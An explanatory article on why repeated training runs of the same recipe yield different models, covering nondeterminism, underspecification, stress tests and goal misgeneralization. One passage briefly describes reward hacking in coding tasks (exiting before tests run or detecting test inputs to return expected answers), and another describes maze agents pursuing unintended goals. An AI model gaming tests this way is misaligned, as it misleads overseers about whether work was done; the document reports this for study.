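# Run-to-run variation in trained AI models and developers' selection among runs

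## What changes when the same training recipe is run twice?

An AI model that answers questions or writes code is a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer starts the weights at random values, then runs an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error, or loss, on a set of examples. Chance affects this process at several points, so training the same network twice with the same code and data normally produces two different models. The two tend to score about the same on standard tests, but they can give different outputs for particular inputs, especially inputs unlike those in the training data.

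### Recipes, runs, seeds and checkpoints

A *recipe* is everything the developer fixes before training starts: the network's architecture, the data, the objective that training maximizes or minimizes, the order of the stages, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update to the network's weights. A *run* is one complete execution of a recipe. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen integer, the *seed*. Reusing the seed reproduces the random choices, and changing it gives a new run of the same recipe. A *checkpoint* is the set of weights saved at one moment of a run. Developers test and release checkpoints, although people often talk about them as if they were recipes.

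Projects differ in what a seed controls. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) use one seed for pretraining, which sets both the initial weights and the data order, and another for post-training, which sets only the order of the examples.

Pretraining and post-training are the main stages of building a language model. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, producing a *base model*. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two main tools of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones.

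*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such sequence. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. From that checkpoint it trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so chance differences in pretraining carry over into every later stage. Pretraining also takes most of the computing power, so it is the most expensive stage to repeat.

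### Where chance enters

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of variation between runs. The initial weights are random. The program shuffles the data and works through it in small batches, so two runs process the examples in different orders. Training on images often involves flipping or cropping them at random. Some recipes add dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, though Chang and colleagues use pretraining runs without it.

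Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model generates its own training material. It samples attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so two runs that sample different attempts can learn different things. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the pixels of an input image, and the seed changes only the order of the prompts and the sampled attempts. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of test accuracy was still 1.7 to 3.1 points on four tasks.

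Sampling can also lead a model to a shortcut. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In the coding tasks in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a program can do this either by quitting before any test runs or by detecting the test inputs and returning the expected answers without solving the problem. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow flawed task, which can be reward hacking.

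The remaining source is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A GPU, the type of chip used for most training, splits long sums among many small processors and may combine the pieces in whatever order they arrive, which no seed controls.

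Developers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training. Summers and Dinneen report a slowdown of around 15% for the GPU library they tested. For the small network in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), training took 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations and 0.18 without. The same paper trained 1,000 models on one machine with the non-deterministic operations and could not reproduce any of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows that a leading developer can avoid most of the slowdown. The company wrote its own low-level GPU routines, which fix the order of addition, and reports minimal overhead. Even so, guarantees of identical results are usually narrow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a standard training framework, guarantees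 them only within one release on one platform. Chang and colleagues got a different model when they repeated a pretraining run on their own machines with the original seed.

Summers and Dinneen tested whether some of these sources of variation matter much more than others. They used a small image classifier with about 90% accuracy and trained 100 models for each source while holding the others fixed.

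| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Accuracy barely changes between runs, but any two models disagree on about one image in ten. That is a lot, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most about 20% of images. If the four sources of variation contributed independently, their variances would add up and the combined standard deviation in the last row would be about 0.47, but it is 0.26. Any one source seems to produce nearly as much variation as all four together.

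In small language models, changing only the initial weights or only the data order seems to vary the final loss about as much as changing both. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each standard deviation comes from only five models, so these estimates are rough.

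### How a tiny difference grows

This happens because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained their classifier twice under fully deterministic conditions, changing one weight in the second run by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network had 41% accuracy and the other 31%, though both ended near 90%. Over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as any source in the table.

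In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked when in training this sensitivity occurs. They trained a small image classifier deterministically up to some step, copied it, disturbed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order. Without the disturbance, the two models stayed identical, so any difference between them must come from the disturbance.

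Distance between weights is a poor measure of how different two networks are, and the main measure in these experiments is the *loss barrier*. Take the final weights θ and θ′ of the twins and mix them in proportion α to 1 − α. The barrier is the largest value, over all mixes, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′),

where L is the loss on the training data. If the barrier is near zero, the twins sit in the same valley of the loss, and blends of the two work as well as either one. A high barrier means a ridge lies between them.

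Changing a single weight at the very start, a disturbance far smaller than ordinary GPU noise, was enough to raise a barrier. The same small disturbances had much less effect after 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. By the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, a tenth the size of the initial weights, affected the barrier. Test accuracy was 88% to 90% throughout. Reordering the neurons of one twin to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the twins probably differ in what they compute and not just in how they arrange it, although a better matching method might show otherwise. The title's metaphor is a little loose, because small differences grow exponentially in a textbook chaotic system and did not do so here.

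These results seem to conflict with another finding of Summers and Dinneen, who kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced randomness, and still got almost the full spread of accuracies. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues disturb a run once, while Summers and Dinneen add new randomness at every later step, and because networks with no barrier between them can still disagree about individual examples. It seems that the first steps largely determine which valley a run ends up in, and that later noise still affects where in the valley it stops.

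It is less clear whether this carries over to post-training, which starts from a base model rather than random weights. An Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, calls training *path-dependent* if irrelevant details such as data order change the outcome. It argues that fine-tuning large language models is path-dependent because their pretraining stops well short of convergence, and that longer pretraining would make fine-tuned models more alike. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but that more pretraining did not consistently make language models more stable. On two of the five language tasks they tried with BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers. OLMo, a model with a billion weights, showed a similar pattern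 on mathematics problems. These results cast more doubt on the predicted benefit of longer pretraining than on the claim that fine-tuning is path-dependent.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Sensitivity explains why runs produce different models, but not why those models can score the same. For that to happen, the training data must not fully determine the model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this condition *underspecification*: a recipe can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

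*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. Suppose a toy model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the shape of the object (+1 for a bird, −1 for a car) and x₂ is the background (+1 for nature, −1 for a city). The model should output +1 for a bird and −1 for a car. In the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁. Every pair of weights that sums to 1, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), therefore has zero error on the training set and on any test set where x₁ and x₂ are also always equal.

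For a bird on a city street, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The first pair gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, a bird. The second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, a car. The third gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is neither.

The initial weights determine which of these models a run produces. The two inputs are always equal in training, so each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value.

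| Initial weights | Weights after training | Output for a bird in nature | Output for a bird in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

Adding a few pictures of birds in cities would help, but adding more photographs like the existing ones or training for longer would not. In this simplified example, the initial difference only persists through training, whereas in a deep network it can grow.

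D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the data favor the wrong feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions on the data it had, so a second run would probably rely on them too. When the problem is underspecification, a second run may well behave differently, so training again with a new seed is one way to tell the two problems apart.

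### Answers, runs and recipes

Three kinds of variation are easy to confuse when someone reports that one model beat another.

The most visible is variation between answers from one checkpoint. Language models usually pick each token at random from a list of weighted options, so the same model can pass a test question once and fail it the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score on a question into two parts:

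total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question.

Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces the variation from randomness in the model's answers. It doesn't remove the variation from the choice of questions, because some questions are harder than others and the model might score differently on another set. If a model gets half of 100 true-or-false questions right, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of 5 correct answers, so another model that gets 52 right is not reliably better.

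The direct way to measure variation between runs of one recipe is to train again, because questioning a single checkpoint can't reveal it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs less compute. They trained 20 language models with a billion weights each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. They also tracked how much scores varied between checkpoints late in a single run. On one science test, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a run spanned 1.7 points. Tests with large variation between checkpoints also tended to show large differences between runs, so checkpoint variation is a useful warning sign, at least for benchmark scores.

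Developers usually want to know whether a new dataset or training schedule helps, but run-to-run variation can be mistaken for the effect of such a change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe an example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. While fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, they spent several weeks treating disappointing scores as a problem with their data, and built five more datasets. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling of answers cannot explain the gap. The usual error bar for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, covers only the choice of questions. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, and every difference between recipes that they had been trying to interpret was smaller than the 7.7-point range between runs.

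They also calculated that to detect a true difference Δ between two recipes nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs give only a crude estimate of σ, and two scores near 76 with one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than steady scatter. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three models still reasoned in Greek throughout, as the training intended, so the seed that lowered one model's accuracy by nearly eight points had no visible effect on that behavior.

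## Can models with equal test scores behave differently on unfamiliar inputs?

They can. Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups used the same recipe to train many models with different seeds, then tested them on inputs that the training data did not cover. The models usually scored within about a point of each other on ordinary tests, but differed by tens of points on some of the unfamiliar inputs. The main objection, that differences between runs are mostly statistical noise, has strong support for ordinary tests, but the same experiments also found real differences on unfamiliar inputs.

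### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in models built for practical use. They trained several models from the same recipe with different seeds and checked that the models did equally well on *in-distribution* data, meaning held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Then they ran *stress tests* on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the training data in some respect that matters when people use the model. A stress test might blur the photographs or use pictures from a new type of camera. The team compared the spread of stress-test scores with the spread on the ordinary test and asked whether chance could explain the stress-test spread. They also checked whether ordinary scores predicted stress-test scores, in which case a developer could find the better model by picking the top scorer on the ordinary test.

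For their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained checkpoint, varying the random seed and using three different methods to draw the new initial weights. Most of the stress tests below come from ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions, here at full strength, to the ordinary test photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

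| Test | ResNet-50 mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) | BiT mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
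| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Pixelating the test photographs cuts ResNet-50's average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% because the test data no longer match the training data. It also raises the standard deviation between copies from 0.1 to 2.4 points, so two copies with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs can easily score 17% and 22% on pixelated ones. The mismatch alone would lower every copy's accuracy by about the same amount, and the extra spread comes from underspecification.

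Some copies therefore perform better on corrupted photographs than others, but a developer can't identify them with the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on any of the corrupted sets. Copies that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another, so there was no generally robust seed to pick. Teney and colleagues conclude from theory that, without further assumptions, developers cannot tell from in-distribution scores which model will do best out of distribution. The size of the effect depends heavily on the stress test, however. On ObjectNet, the spread between ResNet-50 copies was only about twice the spread on ordinary photographs. Ordinary accuracy also predicted ObjectNet accuracy a little better than it predicted accuracy on the corrupted sets, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50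 and 0.47 for BiT.

The team saw the same pattern in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller size of the new test set (287 cases against 3,712) does not easily explain this (p = 0.007). In the two copies the team examined closely, a given predicted probability corresponded to nearly the same actual rate of disease for both copies on the four familiar types of camera. The rates differed on the new camera, so a doctor would have to interpret the same number differently depending on the seed. Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one medical model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*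 (2025) adds this variation to an existing estimate of how often such claims are false, and finds that researchers need stronger evidence when it is included.

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT (340 million weights) five times, then fine-tuned each base model 20 times for each task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress test for this task used sentences that mention an occupation, another person and a pronoun such as "he" or "she", with enough other clues to settle the answer. A model that relies on stereotypes tends to link "she" to a nurse and "he" to a mechanic regardless of the clues. The team measured this tendency as the correlation, across occupations, between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job.

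Ordinary accuracy on the pronoun task ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with job statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different pronoun-resolution systems, so repeating one training recipe produced about as much variation as switching between designs. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was only weakly related to stereotyping on either task, which suggests that a model can do these tasks well without relying on stereotypes.

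Changing the seed can miss underspecification, because it samples only the models that a recipe tends to produce. If 50 seeds all give the same behavior, the data may still allow other behavior that the training algorithm rarely reaches. Teney and colleagues found that different initial weights did not always produce substantially different models, so they trained several models at once and penalized them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input. When answering questions about pictures, three of their models gave identical answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Rerunning a recipe with new seeds is a better guide to what the recipe will produce, but it gives only a lower bound on the variety that the data allow.

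### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen reported a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), a year before the underspecification paper. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In MNLI, the training dataset, the answer tends to be yes when the two sentences share many words. A model can therefore do well by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The stress test, HANS, includes pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

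All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. Their scores on the HANS pairs where matching words suggest the wrong answer were as follows.

| Construction | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
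| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means that the copy applies the shortcut almost every time. No copy scored well here just by answering no to everything, since every copy also got at least 93% on word-matching pairs where yes is correct. Even the best copies were only modestly above chance, so the seed mostly determined how badly a copy failed.

On passive sentences, by contrast, all 100 copies wrongly classified "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers". The recipe seems to produce this error, and a developer could not have fixed it by picking another of the 100 seeds.

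On ordinary examples, the copies were equally accurate and usually gave the same answers. Any two agreed on 93.1% of the 9,815 examples on average, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong. A developer could not have told from these results that the copies handled word order so differently.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally good for the training data, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Later evidence supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether they lay in the same valley of the loss. The grouping almost exactly matched the split between models that used grammar and models that relied on the shortcut.

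Researchers had already seen similar variation on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite Weber and colleagues (2018), who trained 50 copies of a model to replace symbols. All 50 scored over 99% on the ordinary test, but on one unfamiliar set they ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. Weber and colleagues had deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training data. The BERT result showed that the same variation can occur with a large dataset of natural sentences that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

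### Twenty-five pretraining runs

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had also repeated the pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to check this. The researchers pretrained the smaller standard version of BERT 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data, and released all 25 models. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

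The guess was right, although the extra variation was moderate. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, two models fine-tuned from the same base model agreed 88% of the time, compared with 82% for two models from different base models. On ordinary MNLI examples, the figures were 94% and 90%. Accuracy on the HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias, using Winogender, a set of test sentences covering 60 occupations. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they correlated the model's gender associations with job statistics. They trained five small pronoun classifiers on top of each base model without changing the base model. Accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1, almost no relation, to about 0.7.

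Some of that range comes from training the small classifiers. To separate this from the effect of pretraining, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each base model. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages of five scores grouped at random. The two figures would be about the same if pretraining made no difference, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

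A follow-up used 25 classifiers for each of five base models. Four of the base models were closer together than they had first appeared, which shows that individual seeds can be misleading. The fifth still differed, with a bias correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for one of the others (p = 0.009). The full range of 0.1 to 0.7 therefore probably overstates the differences between base models, but some of those differences are real.

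They are also large compared with the effect of deliberately trying to reduce bias. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each base model on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. This lowered the bias correlation by 0.16 on average, less than the 0.20 gap between the two seeds above. A researcher who compared one treated model with one untreated model from a different seed could easily miss the benefit or greatly exaggerate it. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each base model with its own treated version, using a statistical method they call the Multi-Bootstrap.

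### Agents that follow color or shape

The seed can also affect which goal an agent pursues. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied this in a simple maze game. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent acts competently in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

They started from an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. In test mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem, the agent generally went to the gem. A flaw in the original game complicates what this result suggests, which is that the agent had learned to look for color rather than shape. Shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

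Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and used small mazes without dead ends. This fixed the problem and cut the training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the mazes used in training.

The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and measured its competence and its preference separately. Competence was the number of steps it took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which it reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object runs into the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

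The first 100 agents seemed to confirm the earlier result, since most went to the yellow gem rather than the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem, and most remained competent. A researcher who trained and tested only one agent could have concluded that the recipe teaches agents to follow color or to follow shape, depending on the seed.

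This happens because the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it with either one.

Suppose one agent relies on the red grid, where the yellow gem appears but the green line does not. The agent goes to the gem, so it seems to be following color. Another agent relies on the green grid, where both objects appear. It goes to the line, presumably because the line has the familiar shape, so it seems to be following shape. The designers did not intend training to favor either grid.

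This account probably explains much, but not all, of the variation. The first test had not split the agents in the same way, and the researchers suspected the maze backgrounds, whose colors are unevenly distributed across the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. They then made these agents choose between a red line and a green line, which should show the grid each agent uses. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in whether an agent went to the yellow gem or the red line.

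Some results don't fit this explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no ambiguity because red shows up in only one grid. But these agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

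In their largest experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line. White appears in all three grids, so agents can solve the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and then searched the results for unusual behavior. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

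The researchers had 22 measurements for each agent and looked for outliers afterward, so it is not surprising that some agents were unique in some way. The figure of 1 in 512 describes one such oddity and does not measure how often training produces harmful behavior. The researchers also warn that the game may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape. Still, the result shows that a recipe can produce a competent agent with a preference that hundreds of other runs did not reveal.

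### How many runs would reveal a rare outcome?

Suppose each run of a recipe has a probability p of producing some unusual behavior, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least one such run in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one run with an outcome that has probability p, a developer needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs. For p = 1/512, that is about 1,530 runs, roughly three times 512. Training 512 agents gives a 63% chance of seeing a 1-in-512 outcome. Training 25 models, as Sellam and colleagues did, gives about 5%, and training one gives 0.2%.

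Training the maze agents 1,530 times would take about 1,000 GPU hours, which is feasible. Pretraining BERT that many times would take about 19 years if the runs were done one after another on the hardware that Sellam and colleagues used, and current language models are much larger than BERT.

The true rate is also very uncertain because the estimate depends on a single agent. One case in 512 is compatible with a rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 (a 95% confidence interval), so the required number of runs could be between about 270 and 60,000. Similarly, if a developer sees no sign of some behavior in 25 runs, the recipe could still produce it in up to about 11% of runs, at the same level of confidence.

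All of this assumes the developer would notice the behavior. Agent-439's preference shows up only in a maze with a white gem and a yellow line, so more runs would not help unless the developer tested them in such a maze.

### Is the variation just noise?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, makes the most careful case that variation between runs is mostly harmless and inevitable. Jordan argues that it is harmless because the runs hardly differ in quality, and some score higher on a particular set of test questions by chance.

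Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Even so, choosing the run with the best test score would have gained almost nothing on new pictures. Jordan tested this by dividing the 10,000 test pictures into two halves, since runs that were really better would do well on both. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

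A run's errors on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs got one picture right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8% did. A run's total score is therefore like the number of heads from thousands of separate coin flips, where each coin has its own bias. Some runs score higher than others by chance, without being better at recognizing pictures.

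This also gives a way to estimate how much the runs differ in quality. Jordan calculates how much the scores would vary from independent errors alone and subtracts that from the variance actually observed:

variance in true accuracy ≈ observed variance − variance expected from independent errors.

The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

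The argument that test scores inevitably vary between runs relies on a pattern that Jiang and colleagues (2021) found. If 30% to 40% of runs label certain pictures as cats, then about 30% to 40% of those pictures really are cats. Runs therefore disagree about hard-to-classify pictures, and their scores on any finite test set must vary. For tasks with two categories, Jordan proves that the variance of the score is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples, provided that the runs barely differ in true accuracy. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, even if every run would do equally well on new data.

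The argument covers average accuracy on in-distribution data after long enough training. Jordan notes exceptions. When training stopped after 4 passes through the data rather than 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. On one task, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the standard BERT and 2.08 points for the large version.

The most relevant exception is a change in the data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet and estimated the true variation between them on five test sets.

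| Test set | True standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The standard deviation on drawings is more than seven times that on ordinary photographs. So Jordan's argument does not apply to the stress-test results, and Jordan's own data support them. D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the spread among their 50 ResNet-50 copies. It easily could on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203), but it probably could not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002). Jordan also found that performance on one unfamiliar set was almost unrelated to performance on another, except for a weak link between the two sets that contain sketches.

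These image differences are small in absolute terms. Among 50 runs, Jordan would expect about one pair to differ by more than a point on drawings, whereas McCoy and colleagues found a 66-point range for swapped subjects and objects. Runs can differ when the data shift, but how much they differ depends on the task and on whether the training data allow very different strategies.

"Harmless" also refers only to the average. The picture that 36.2% of runs got right is an ordinary test picture, and whether a given model labels it correctly depends on the seed. This matters little for total accuracy, but it could matter a good deal to a patient whose scan is a borderline case.

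The argument also does not automatically extend to properties other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeats the split-test comparison for certified robustness, which concerns whether one can prove that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. Across only 10 seeds, the gap between the most and least robust models was 83%. Jordan had found a correlation of 3.1% between a run's accuracy on separate sets of test data, but the correlations for robustness were 96.3% and 45.5%, so a seed that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. The paper cautions that these two figures are too far apart to conclude that this always holds.

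Newer models also vary from run to run on stress tests. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapts a language model to recognize speech, using six seeds. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. With six seeds, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it does not show that models with better scores on familiar recordings tend to do worse on unfamiliar ones.

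The speech results also show how a difference in overall accuracy can look like a difference in how models handle accents. The gap in error rates between accents varied strongly with the seed, but it closely tracked the overall error rate (a correlation of 0.94), so most of that variation reflected how well each model recognized speech in general. The gap between genders had almost no correlation with overall error (0.004), so general accuracy cannot explain why it varied.

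## How much do language models differ from run to run?

Language models trained separately with the same recipe usually get similar average scores, but they often choose different answers to individual questions and refuse different requests. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than current assistants. Researchers have compared test scores across repeated pretraining runs for models with up to 7 billion weights, but they have compared refusals only for models with up to 1 billion.

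### Fifty small pretraining runs

Much of the early work studied BERT, which fills in missing words, whereas current assistants are built on models that predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable the pretraining of such models is by repeating it for Pythia, a family of research models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The study added nine runs at each size to the existing one, for a total of 50. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens. The seed set both the initial weights and how the program grouped documents into batches.

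At each size, average accuracy was similar across seeds, with two exceptions described below. The models also went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. Their individual answers were less consistent. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

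On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models spread their answers evenly over them, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Two runs with nearly the same score would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Agreement had been higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, probably because all the models started out with the same wrong default answers. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests. In Sellam and colleagues' study of BERT, by contrast, extra measurements showed that some base models really did differ.

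The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models. The team identified them by looking for runs whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. In both runs, the training loss had spiked and accuracy had suddenly dropped. The weights in these runs had begun to change in unusual ways long before the scores fell, which suggests that a developer could stop such runs early. But the team could reliably predict final accuracy from the weights only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time a developer has paid for most of the run.

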